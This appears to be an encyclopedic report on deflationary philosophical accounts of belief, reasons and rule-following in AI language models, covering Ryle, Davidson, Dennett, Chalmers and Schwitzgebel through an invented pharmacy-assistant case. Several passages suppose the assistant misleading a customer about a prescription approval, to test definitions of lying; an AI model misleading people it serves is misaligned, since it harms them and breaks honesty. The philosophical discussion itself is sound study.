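# Deflationary accounts of rules, reasons and beliefs in AI systems

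## What is attributed to AI systems, and what makes an account deflationary

Deflationary accounts of rules, reasons and beliefs are philosophical theories about what it takes for a statement like "the program believes the file is missing" to be true. On these accounts, a system can follow a rule, give a reason or hold a belief because of the role that its states and outputs play in what it does and in its dealings with others, and no further fact about an inner mind is needed. The theories come from mid-twentieth-century work on human beings. They are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because people now describe language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the words they use for one another.

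In an invented case, a customer asks a pharmacy's online assistant to double the dose on a repeat prescription and says her doctor has approved it. The assistant declines, citing the pharmacy's policy that only a prescriber may change a dose. It writes that it thinks she is mistaken, because her record contains no such approval. A pharmacist reading the exchange would naturally say that the assistant followed a rule, gave a reason for refusing, and believed the customer was wrong.

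### The rule and the belief

A rule is a kind of norm. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains norms as principles or codes that prescribe actions and so make it right or wrong to do certain things. Its example is etiquette, which prescribes a handshake at a first meeting in some countries and a kiss on both cheeks in others. A system can conform to a norm without following it. A crashed chat window, for example, would also leave the dose unchanged, but it would not be following pharmacy policy. To follow the rule, the assistant would have to treat it as a standard by which its own behaviour can be right or wrong, and it is far from obvious what that would amount to in software.

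Belief is a propositional attitude, a state of taking some stance towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form of such attitudes as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P a sentence, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life" or "Yifeng doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides them into belief-like and desire-like attitudes by their direction of fit. A belief succeeds when it fits the world, and a desire succeeds when the world comes to fit it. Someone can believe a thing without thinking about it, so the pharmacist's report covers more than the one sentence on the screen. If the assistant believes that there is no approval, that should also show elsewhere, for instance when the customer asks it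 to tell the dispensary that the doctor has agreed.

Philosophers usually spell out "showing in other places" in terms of either dispositions or functional roles. A disposition is a tendency to do something if the circumstances arise; a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. The dispositions that go with believing P include assenting when somebody asserts P, showing surprise when P turns out false, and relying on P in carrying out a plan. An observer can test for these from the outside. A functional role is the place of a state within the system, whatever that state consists of, in a network of causes and effects. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, functionalists about belief specify this role partly through input conditions, the kinds of event that typically cause a belief. The rest of the role is what the state then does in inference and action.

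### Causes, reasons and good reasons

Saying that the assistant gave a reason conflates several questions. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates them using the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. A normative reason is a fact that favours an action, such as the fact that the tax will reduce child obesity. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which someone acts. A corrupt minister might introduce the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case reducing child obesity is a good reason for the tax but not the reason she acts on.

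The reason that explains an act can differ both from the reason the agent acts on and from any reason that favours the act. Othello kills Desdemona on the grounds that she has been unfaithful. She has been faithful, so there is no infidelity to favour the killing. The fact that he believes she has been unfaithful explains it, but he deliberates about her conduct and hardly at all about his own state of mind.

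In the pharmacy, the good reason for declining is that patients can be harmed when doses change without a prescriber. The refusal might be explained by the developer's training, which months earlier rewarded refusals in conversations like this one. The assistant's message suggests that its own reason was the policy, but neither fact settles whether it was.

In an influential 1963 account, Donald Davidson argued that the reason on which a person acts is the one that causes her action. For example, she may have two reasons to hoover early in the morning, that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but act on only one of them. Many philosophers also require that the agent see something good about the action. Warren Quinn gave the example of a person who turns on a radio out of a brute disposition, seeing no point in it, and who seems not to be acting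 for a reason. A refusal that training has drilled into a model seems to resemble this person's behaviour. Critics of the extra condition reply that animals and young children seem to act for reasons without being able to think of their actions as good. If so, the condition is too demanding for machines as well.

### What a language model does

Engineers can describe the assistant's reply without using any of this vocabulary. A language model, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, is an artificial neural network: layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights little by little so as to reduce the network's errors on some task. For a language model the task is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every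 candidate,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

so that after "To be or not to" it might put the highest probability on "be". To produce a longer text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the lengthened sequence. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets the processing of each token draw on the others. This is how a model can connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

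In pretraining, developers train a model on text and code, often trillions of words. The resulting base model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers then train the base model further on example prompts with suitable responses, and afterwards use human rankings of its outputs to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless.

A prompt is the text that the model receives. In a deployed product, it commonly contains instructions from the company as well as the user's message. The pharmacy's policy could affect the assistant in two ways. It might be written in the prompt, or post-training might have left the model with a tendency to refuse such requests, even though the rule is not written anywhere in the system.

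Developers also train many recent models to write out a chain of thought, which is intermediate text, before they answer. The extra text lets a model solve problems that need many successive steps. Whether this text records the reasons for the answer is disputed. Agents, in the engineering sense, connect a language model to tools, databases and other software, so that its output can start a search or change a file. The pharmacy assistant would need such a connection to look up the customer's record.

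Some people conclude from such a description that talk of belief refers to nothing in the system. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy". People who commit it ignore post-training, which optimises the network for more than prediction, and mistake the training objective for a full description of what the system does. Exposing the fallacy still leaves open whether talk of belief refers to anything. If the pharmacist's report is true, we still need to explain what makes it true.

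### What makes an account deflationary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical alien, Rudolfo, of unknown constitution, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. He behaves in every way like his neighbours. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, although nobody knows what goes on inside his head, or whether he has anything like a brain. A philosopher with a deflationary account of belief accepts this. On that account, the pattern in what Rudolfo does and would do is enough for him to have the belief, and no discovery about his internal workings could show that he lacked it while the pattern held. Deflationary accounts of rules and reasons also rely on patterns of behaviour, but those patterns usually include other people correcting mistakes and asking for justifications.

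Someone who accepts a deflationary account of belief may still deny that a particular language model believes anything, on the ground that its behaviour is not coherent enough. They also need not accept deflationary accounts of other mental states. Shevlin (2026), in *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality*, distinguishes "shallow" mental concepts, which apply largely regardless of the underlying mechanism, from "deep" ones, which depend on it. His evidence for deep concepts includes aphantasia, a reported lack of mental imagery. People with the condition do well on tasks that others solve by imagery, such as mentally rotating objects, yet we say that they manage without imagery rather than that they have a different kind of imagery. Shevlin places nausea and pain among the deep concepts and belief and desire among the shallow ones. His classification of belief has to be argued for, but if it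 is right, a deflationary account of belief fits the concept that people already use.

The line of thought goes back to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked the view that verbs such as "know", "believe" and "intend" stand for episodes in a private stream of consciousness. If they did, he argued, no one could ever be sure that a remark about another person's mind contained any truth. But people make such remarks constantly, mostly get them right, and correct them when they are wrong. We defend the claim that someone believes something by pointing to what she says and does and to her circumstances.

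The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* argues that the argument counts equally against the view that hidden computations or neural events make such claims true. On that reading, an engineer who examined the network's internals to find out whether the assistant *really* believed the customer was wrong would be repeating the old mistake. Many of Ryle's successors, including Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, kept the link between mind and behaviour but insisted that mental terms refer to inner causes, since otherwise citing a belief would explain nothing.

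In a related argument, Ryle held that intelligent action cannot always require consulting a rule first. Consulting a rule can itself be done well or badly, so it would require consulting another rule, and so on without end. Some intelligent action must therefore come before its rules. Ryle remarked that there were reasoners before Aristotle and strategists before Clausewitz. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in his later work, also tried not to overstate the role of rules in explaining what people do.

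For Ryle, a reason is something like a railway ticket, which entitles the passenger to travel but does not help the pistons move the train. Listing the ticket among the moving parts would be a category mistake, the error of treating a thing of one logical type as if it belonged to another. On this view, Davidson's causal account of reasons looks like the same mistake. Davidson could reply that the ticket comparison does not solve the hoovering case, because both reasons entitle the person to hoover and only one of them moved her to do it.

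Textbooks usually describe Ryle as a behaviourist who wanted to translate talk of minds into talk of behaviour. The encyclopedia entry disputes this with good reason, because the claim that we have ways of settling many disputes about what people believe is much weaker than the claim that talk of belief can be translated in this way. Tanney (2015), in *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, adds that Ryle is hard to classify as either a realist or an anti-realist, partly because he thought that sentences about minds have many uses besides stating facts. Ryle has also directly influenced present-day theories. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, was inspired by Ryle's dispositions to behave, and added dispositions to think and to have experiences.

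The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and that this is different from describing the state empirically. He also held that to say the German word "rot" means red is, roughly, to say that it has the role in German that "red" has in English. On this view, there is no need for a separate meaning to which both words are attached. Sellars still accepted that people have inner episodes such as thoughts, and suggested that people could have come to speak of them as part of a theory that explains behaviour and is modelled on speech. Later deflationary accounts of reason-giving take up his treatment of meaning and justification.

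### Neighbouring positions and a clash of terms

An eliminativist holds that the sentence "The assistant thinks the customer is mistaken" is false because beliefs do not exist. Few people who deny that AI systems have beliefs also deny that human beings do. The more common view is that human beings have beliefs, but that ascribing them to a language model is a category error caused by anthropomorphism.

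An instrumentalist uses sentences that attribute rules, reasons or beliefs to an AI system because they are useful, without claiming that they are true. Shevlin describes a version in which users treat the assistant like a character in a novel, whose next move they can predict without supposing that the character is real. On a deflationary account, such sentences can be literally true. The distinction is not sharp, since anyone who explains their truth by predictive success must still explain what "true" adds to "useful".

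Robust realists think the pattern is not enough to make the sentence true. They also require a particular inner fact, such as a representation with the right content and causes, or conscious experience. Fodor argued that commonsense psychology predicts people so well because beliefs really exist, as discrete structures in the brain. A robust realist can therefore accept that a machine has beliefs if it has the right structures, but would suspend judgment on Rudolfo until somebody had looked inside.

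The word "deflationism" has a second, nearly opposite use in the literature on AI. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses "inflationism" for the view that at least some attributions of mentality to language models are accurate or appropriate, and "deflationism" for the denial of that view. A follower of Ryle who grants that a chatbot has beliefs is an inflationist in this sense. Millière and Buckner likewise speak of a "deflationary account" when critics attribute a model's successes to memorisation and shallow pattern matching.

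In this report, "deflationary" has the first sense, describing an account that requires no deeper inner fact, and arguments for denying minds to machines are called debunking arguments. This classification also differs from that of Grzankowski and colleagues, who count Fodor's theory of belief as metaphysically undemanding because it requires much less than consciousness does. Fodor's theory still requires an inner representation, so here it is a rival to the deflationary accounts.

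### What depends on the answer

People already act on the mental states they attribute to AI systems. Shevlin cites a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which roughly a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. This is a stronger claim than saying a chatbot has beliefs, and a user who infers consciousness from beliefs may trust or confide in a system on false grounds. Shevlin also points to consequences for policy and law.

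Definitions of deception depend on belief. On a traditional definition, to lie is to say what one believes to be false, intending the hearer to believe it. Suppose that the doctor's approval was in the record after all. Whether the assistant lied to the customer or made an error depends on what it believed. If language models have no beliefs, it cannot have lied, however badly it misled her. A safety auditor with a deflationary account would check whether the assistant acts elsewhere as though the approval exists, for instance by passing the higher dose to the stock system. An auditor who thinks beliefs require inner representations would want evidence from the network's internal states, and might reject the behavioural test as irrelevant.

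## Belief as a pattern that predicts behaviour

An auditor who judges the pharmacy assistant by its conduct needs a theory of which patterns of conduct amount to a belief. The best-known such theory is interpretationism, which holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict what it does, assuming it is roughly rational. Donald Davidson defended a version that began with the problem of understanding a stranger's language, and Daniel Dennett defended one that began with the problem of predicting what a thing will do next.

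### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson imagined an interpreter among people whose language nobody has translated. A speaker utters a certain sentence whenever rain begins. To work out what the sentence means, the interpreter has to know what the speaker believes, but his words are her main evidence about his beliefs. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true. She concludes that he believes it is raining, and takes the sentence to mean that. She can attribute mistakes to him later, once she understands enough of what he says to recognise them. Davidson thought charity was more than a useful method, because he held that a creature has beliefs only if an interpreter could find them mostly true.

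*Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) contrasts this with the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who required only that a person's degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability. Someone could meet that standard while believing almost anything. Davidson added charity and triangulation, in which two people respond to the same object and to each other's responses. The shared object determines what their beliefs are about. The pharmacy assistant comes closer to triangulation than a language model connected only to its prompt, because the assistant and the pharmacist can both consult the customer's record and correct each other about it.

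### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as forecasters do with the weather. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers built it to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to satisfy those desires based on those beliefs.

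In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that turns towards the kitchen after its battery light comes on. An observer can explain the turn by supposing that the robot believes its battery is low, believes the docking station is in the kitchen, and wants to recharge. The observer can also use these attributions to predict that the robot will continue to the docking station. Prediction tests the attributions harder than explanation does, because an observer who already knows what the robot did can choose beliefs that fit.

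Taking the physical stance towards a language model would mean following billions of arithmetic operations. The design stance is easier, but knowing that a model produces likely next tokens gives little idea of how it will answer a question about a prescription. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that thinking of the model as graphics cards and network layers hardly helps someone trying to get useful work out of it. So in practice people take the intentional stance.

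The stance's predictions depend on the assumption that the system is rational, but Dennett declined to define rationality. Datteri quotes him as answering "I don't say" when the question is what rationality is. Dennett did say that it is neither logical consistency nor believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. He never tied it to decision theory, in which a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected value. Datteri concludes that the stance gives no precise predictions until someone specifies what rationality involves. People also attribute beliefs to those they regard as irrational, so an observer might accept that the vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and still expect it to do something silly.

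Dennett's remarks on whether the beliefs are real seem to conflict. In 1978 he called beliefs and desires idealised fictions in a calculus for predicting action, and Datteri reads him as an instrumentalist. But in 1981, in a passage that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, he wrote that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The pharmacist's report about the assistant is a convenient fiction on the first reading and true on the second.

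### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to explain what makes the second reading right. He compared beliefs with centres of gravity. You can't find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but it helps predict when the chair will tip over. He contrasted centres of gravity with another abstract object, his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which has the same metaphysical status but no scientific value. He thought centres of gravity are real because they are somehow good abstract objects.

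He had a more exact test for patterns. Data contain a pattern if some description of them, even one nobody has found, is shorter than the bit map, which lists the data item by item. The website Geometry Matters illustrates this with Tyler Millhouse's six images of a checkerboard, each with more random noise than the last. Every image is 65 kilobytes uncompressed. The clean one compresses to 1 kilobyte, the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58, and the noisiest stays at 65. The noisiest image therefore contains no pattern that the compression software can use, and the others contain one to different degrees.

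The same calculation works for belief. Suppose the auditor puts 100 yes/no questions to the pharmacy assistant, such as whether the dispensary may release the higher dose and whether someone should ring the surgery. One reply takes one bit to record, so the full list of replies takes 100 bits. Now suppose that the auditor attributes to the assistant the belief that no doctor has approved the change, together with a desire to follow the pharmacy's policy, and that this predicts all but 5 of the replies. Instead of listing every reply, she can state the attribution and name the exceptions. There are 75,287,520 ways of choosing 5 questions out of 100, so naming the right 5 takes

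log₂ C(100, 5) ≈ 26 bits.

She must also state the number of exceptions, which takes about 7 bits, and the belief itself, which takes about 10 bits if she picks it from an agreed set of a thousand candidates. The total is 43 bits, well under half the length of the list.

Naming 40 exceptions takes log₂ C(100, 40) ≈ 93 bits, which saves at most 7 bits over listing the replies. The rest of the description takes more than that, so the auditor might as well list the replies.

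Dennett gave a rougher version of the test in an interview that Boda's *Sociophysics* (2022) quotes: "can you make money betting on it?" This test is easier to pass when there is little data. An attribution that is right for 60 of 100 replies would make money at even odds, although it compresses nothing. With more data, the two tests agree. Over 10,000 replies with 4,000 exceptions, naming the exceptions takes about 9,700 bits, which saves nearly 300 bits, easily more than it takes to state the belief. Such a pattern is real but weak, and it would be odd to attribute a belief to the assistant on that basis. Interpretationists therefore have to decide how strong a pattern must be before it counts as a belief.

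A pattern that compresses the assistant's answers well may not be a belief. If the assistant answered "no" to all 100 questions, the shortest description would be that it always says no. To find evidence of a belief, the auditor has to choose questions that a believer would answer with a mix of "yes" and "no", ideally questions connected to different tasks.

### Applying the definition to AI systems

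Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman formulated interpretationism for AI systems in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). As Smolin and Wilder report it in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the view is that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

The "if" makes the account deflationary, because good prediction is enough for belief. The "only if" excludes beliefs that make no difference to action. If the sentence "no approval exists" were stored in the assistant's network but never affected what the assistant did, it would not count as a belief. Predicting behaviour also requires attributing beliefs and desires together. The belief that there is no approval predicts a refusal if the assistant wants to follow the policy, but might predict a false reassurance if it wants above all to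 please the customer. The words "sufficiently well" do not specify how good the prediction must be.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, had already used interpretationism to consider cases in which a model makes up a name and uses it to refer to a new thing. Such cases are hard to explain if models only pass on what people have written, and easier to explain if models have beliefs and intentions. On an interpretationist account, models could have these without being conscious or even intelligent.

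Whether any model meets the definition is an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder have begun to measure how well a single degree of belief predicts a model's replies to different questions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) thought the evidence was inconclusive on whether models' outputs are stable enough for the models to count as pursuing goals.

### Quasi-belief

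The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to use the definition without first settling whether it is right about belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argued that the systems people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and he attached these to threads of conversation rather than to the model as a whole. A system has a quasi-belief that P if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that P, which roughly means that the interpretation makes sense of its behaviour and helps predict it in a wide range of further cases. Interpretationists, whom Chalmers calls interpretivists, offer this definition as a theory of belief, while his quasi-interpretivism only stipulates what "quasi-belief" means.

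Every quasi-belief is a belief if interpretationism is true, but if it is false, some quasi-beliefs lack whatever else belief requires. People also have quasi-beliefs, because their behaviour can be interpreted in the same way. Saying that an assistant quasi-believes something therefore doesn't imply that it doesn't believe it, though readers could easily come to think so because "quasi" usually means "not really".

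The concept of quasi-belief is useful in practice. A programmer may want to know whether a coding agent quasi-believes it is writing for Linux or for Windows, since the two need different commands. She can test this against the code it writes without taking a position in the philosophy of mind. Quasi-beliefs can also combine with quasi-desires to explain behaviour. If a model quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can and quasi-believes that a certain solution would help most, it will give that solution, other things being equal.

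Attributing only quasi-beliefs to a model becomes a problem when something depends on whether it has real beliefs. Suppose an auditor finds that the assistant told the customer the approval was not in the record, while quasi-believing that it was. If lying requires real belief, the auditor still cannot say whether the assistant lied. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, argues that philosophers will eventually have to settle whether a model has quasi-beliefs or beliefs. He observes that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' statements back into questions, might be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model does not feel to him like one of degree.

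Chalmers can reply that for many purposes the answer does not matter. An engineer who wants to stop the assistant from misleading customers needs to predict when it will do so, and attributing quasi-beliefs to it is enough for that.

### Thermostats and over-ascription

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room is colder than that. We can predict this perfectly by assuming that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is colder. Many people think that a theory must be wrong if it implies that a thermostat has beliefs.

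Some interpretationists accept that even very simple systems may have beliefs. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*, Dennett sometimes extended the intentional stance even to a thermostat, and Lederman and Mahowald allow that very simple creatures may have attitudes. A thermostat's beliefs would be few and would hardly combine with one another, so calling it a believer is a modest claim. But on this view, having beliefs would not by itself make a chatbot remarkable either.

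A stricter interpretationist can require that attributing beliefs to a system predict its behaviour better than the physical and design stances do. For a thermostat, the rule "on below 20 degrees, off above" is as short as a story about its beliefs and works just as well, so the story adds nothing. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, apply this test to Wilson, the volleyball with a painted face that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. The ball moves only when something pushes it, so Chuck's ideas about Wilson's feelings don't help him predict its movements. If a second castaway formed his own theory of Wilson, we would have no reason to expect it to agree with Chuck's. By contrast, two users of a chatbot can each guess whether it will refuse a request and use its reply to correct their guesses.

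Keeling and Street speak of beating both the bit map and lower-level explanations, but these are different standards. The thermostat's "belief" meets only the first. The second fits ordinary judgements better, but it makes belief depend on which other descriptions are available. If engineers found a short mechanical formula that predicted the pharmacy assistant just as well, the assistant would lose its beliefs without any change in its behaviour. Dennett had reason to resist this result, since he argued that Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would still miss a real pattern if they failed to see us as believers.

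A third reply adds a condition. Davidson held that only a creature with a language and the concept of belief can have beliefs, which excludes thermostats but also dogs and babies. Other philosophers would add a condition on inner structure, partly to exclude a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table, but adding that condition means giving up the deflationary account.

*How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (DeVita 2026) extends the complaint from thermostats to language models. DeVita argues that the interpretationist ascribes too many mental states, because a coherent story about a system can be false. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's route by saying that it wants to survey the flat for dust, but he thinks this explanation does not match reality. He holds that words such as "believe" and "know" refer to states of minds and brains, and that applying them to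 AI systems encourages people to think these systems have the same states as living things. He finds quasi-beliefs no better. He thinks explanations that use them are hollow, since they are psychological in name only, and could miss whatever distinctive states an AI system does have.

DeVita proposes a "B-state" in place of belief. A query picks out a set of possible answers, the system compares these with the information it holds, and it gives an output with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. For example, it might answer that the sky is probably blue.

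The risk that users will be misled is real and justifies care in product design and journalism, but the charge of over-ascription is circular as an argument against interpretationism. Interpretationists would be over-ascribing beliefs if "believe" referred to brain states, but they deny that it does, and people used the word competently long before they knew anything about brains. DeVita's alternative also leaves out much of what belief explains. A B-state concerns how a system answers a query, whereas the belief that there is no approval should also affect whether the assistant releases the drug. By his own account, a system has a B-state only if it can be interpreted as handling information in the right way, so his alternative still depends on interpretation.

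### Rival interpretations

Two auditors might read the pharmacy assistant's 100 replies differently. One says the assistant believes that no doctor has approved the new dose. The other says it believes that a doctor has approved the dose but that approvals do not count until they reach the record. Each auditor might predict 95 replies correctly and count a different 5 as mistakes. Their two accounts would then compress the data equally well, even though the auditors disagree about what the assistant believes.

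The auditors can usually separate such hypotheses by asking more questions, such as whether any doctor has agreed to the change. The philosophical difficulty is that two interpretations might still fit the evidence equally well after every possible question. Davidson thought that the remaining differences would be like those between Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for recording the same facts. Dennett went further in *Real Patterns*, accepting that two interpretations might attribute substantially different beliefs, and even yield different predictions, with no deeper fact about which was right. In that case there might be no fact about whether the assistant lied. An interpretationist can say that the same is sometimes true of people, as when nobody, including the person herself, can tell whether she deceived herself or merely forgot.

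Formal work makes the choice of interpretation explicit. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) describes an interpretation as a map that assigns to each internal state of a system a probability distribution over something hidden from it. The map must meet certain conditions, but the observer, not the system, chooses it. Without strict conditions, attribution becomes trivial. Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number could encode any behaviour if an observer could connect it to actions however she liked. They therefore require, among other things, that the probability of taking an action rise steadily with the degree of belief that favours it.

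Keeling and Street offer further grounds for choosing between interpretations. In their example, Roberta and Callum play *Dungeons and Dragons* as a Ruthless Queen and a long-winded bard. An observer could predict the game by attributing minds to both players and both characters, four in all, or only to the players, who have beliefs about their characters. Keeling and Street prefer the two-mind interpretation because it involves fewer minds. It also still works when Roberta does something out of character and Callum stops the game to object.

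McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, doubts that any such criterion can separate real patterns from unreal ones. There are infinitely many ways to divide a set of data into pattern and noise, and he argues that if any pattern is real, all of them are. Measuring how much each pattern compresses the data answers part of this objection. Suppose someone claims that the assistant says yes to odd-numbered questions and no to even-numbered ones, with 50 exceptions. Naming the exceptions takes 96 bits, and adding their number and the rule makes the description longer than the list of answers. Most arbitrary patterns fail in this way. The test is less decisive between patterns that do save space, partly because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. An interpretationist can accept a few close rivals, provided that they agree on most of what the system will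 do.

### What counts as behaviour

Saying that the assistant declined a request or told the customer something already describes it in terms that normally apply to speakers with intentions. If the evidence for belief consists of refusals and statements, the interpretationist seems to have assumed a mind in describing the evidence. The prefix "quasi" does not avoid this problem, since Chalmers defines quasi-belief in terms of behaviour. Some writers therefore prefer to speak of a model's "output".

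An auditor can describe the evidence well in neutral terms, as the sequence of tokens that the software produced after a given prompt. But the belief that there is no approval predicts that the assistant will produce one of the thousands of sentences that mean, roughly, that it cannot find an approval, rather than any particular sequence. To check this prediction, the auditor has to sort sentences by meaning.

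The auditor can do that without assuming that the assistant means anything. "No approval is on file" has a meaning in English no matter who or what produces it, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a model's new sentences may inherit their meaning from the human writing in its training data. The auditor can also rely less on sentences, because when an agent changes a file or releases a prescription, she can see the result without reading the agent's words.

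The auditor still has to decide which outputs are answers and which are fiction, quotation or play-acting. If the customer asks for a short story in which the doctor approves the dose, the assistant will write that the doctor approved it, but that sentence should not count as evidence of a belief. Davidson faced a version of this problem with human beings, because his interpreter starts from the fact that a speaker holds a sentence true, which is already an attitude. He thought this acceptable because an interpreter can often tell that someone holds a sentence true before knowing what it means. With a language model, the auditor can treat the classification as part of her hypothesis about what the assistant believes. She has grounds for counting certain outputs as answers if doing so helps her predict what the assistant does with prescriptions. Otherwise, she should revise the classification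 or stop attributing the belief.

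## Belief as a set of dispositions, as a useful fiction, and as ordinary talk has it

An interpretationist looks only at what a system does, but people often want more than that from a report of someone's belief. A woman who asks whether her friend likes her new coat wants to know both what the friend will say about it and what the friend privately thinks on seeing it. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* offers an account of belief that covers both and still ignores how the believer works inside.

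### What counts as the surface

Superficialism about a property is the view that whether something has the property depends entirely on readily observable facts about it. Superficialists can disagree about which facts count as readily observable. One might count a robot as a cat if it looks and acts enough like one, while another might also require a cat's internal organs but ignore its DNA. Davidson and Dennett are superficialists about belief who hold that whether something has a belief depends entirely on how it behaves in its environment.

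Schwitzgebel's account of belief has a wider surface, which includes more than behaviour. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous has behavioural dispositions, such as to say so and to refuse to wear them. She also has phenomenal dispositions, which are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as revulsion at the sight of a pair. Her cognitive dispositions lead to further mental states, such as a lower opinion of a friend who wears them. This looks circular, because a low opinion is itself a belief. Schwitzgebel responds by defining all such states together, by their places in a network that connects them to behaviour and experience. The surface does not include brain states or low-level functional organisation.

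These dispositions hold only other things being equal. The believer may keep quiet to spare the feelings of a friend who is proud of a new pair of dungarees, and she might wear a pair herself to put off an unwanted suitor. Even wearing them fits the belief, since her plan makes sense only if she thinks they are hideous.

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. Being an extravert means being disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do. Something in an extravert's brain produces those dispositions, but a person with a very different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted. His counterpart to Rudolfo is an alien that recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees and has the corresponding feelings. Its internal workings are as different from ours as they could be while still producing these reactions. He thinks most of us would say that it finds dungarees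 hideous.

Schwitzgebel's "schmelief" argument addresses the objection that intuitions about aliens prove little because science could discover what belief really is, as it did with water. Suppose Trina and Jordan have the same dispositions about dungarees but different internal architectures, and philosophers rule that Trina believes dungarees are hideous while Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would want a third word for what the two have in common. That word would be the useful one, because we care about what our friends will do, feel and infer, and we rarely know their architecture. Schwitzgebel concludes that what this third word would mean is what "believe" meant, or should have meant, all along.

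This is a good argument about everyday usefulness. It has less force against a psychologist who studies how human memory stores information and may need to distinguish Trina from Jordan. Schwitzgebel does not object to such research, but he regards it as the science of one kind of creature. He argues that a general theory of belief should not exclude machines or aliens merely because of how they are built.

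### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief. If someone avoided dungarees and called them hideous but felt delight whenever she saw them, we would hesitate to say that she believed they were hideous. On his view, a system that behaved like a believer but had no experiences would be at best an in-between case. The pharmacy assistant might behave flawlessly and still not fully believe that there is no approval. Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time, because every test for it relies on a disputed theory.

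Schwitzgebel's account is deflationary about architecture but not about consciousness, which it counts as part of the surface. This is odd for language models. A person can readily observe her own experiences, but nobody knows how to check whether a language model has any, even though engineers can read every number in the network.

To avoid waiting for an answer about consciousness, he introduces belief*, which has the behavioural side of belief and carries no commitment to experience. A language model believes* that P if, roughly, it meets five conditions:

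1. It consistently outputs P, or something with similar content, when someone asks about P directly.
2. It frequently does so when P is relevant to other text it is producing, such as an answer that P would support.
3. It rarely outputs the negation of P or an apparent admission of ignorance about P, and the same goes for whatever follows straightforwardly from P and its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes a later output of Q easier.
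5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

Schwitzgebel leaves words such as "frequently" vague on purpose. An attribution of belief* need only be good enough for the purpose at hand.

On 11 March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron. It then gave manganese the atomic number 25, worked out that the answer must be element 27, and called that iron too. Finally, it listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27 and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. At other times it simply got the question right or wrong. It therefore failed the first condition, because its answers varied, and the third, because "iron" is incompatible with the right answer. It arguably also failed the fourth, because it wrote "iron" even after working out the number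 27. By contrast, he thought that models of the time were stable enough about Paris being the capital of France to believe* it.

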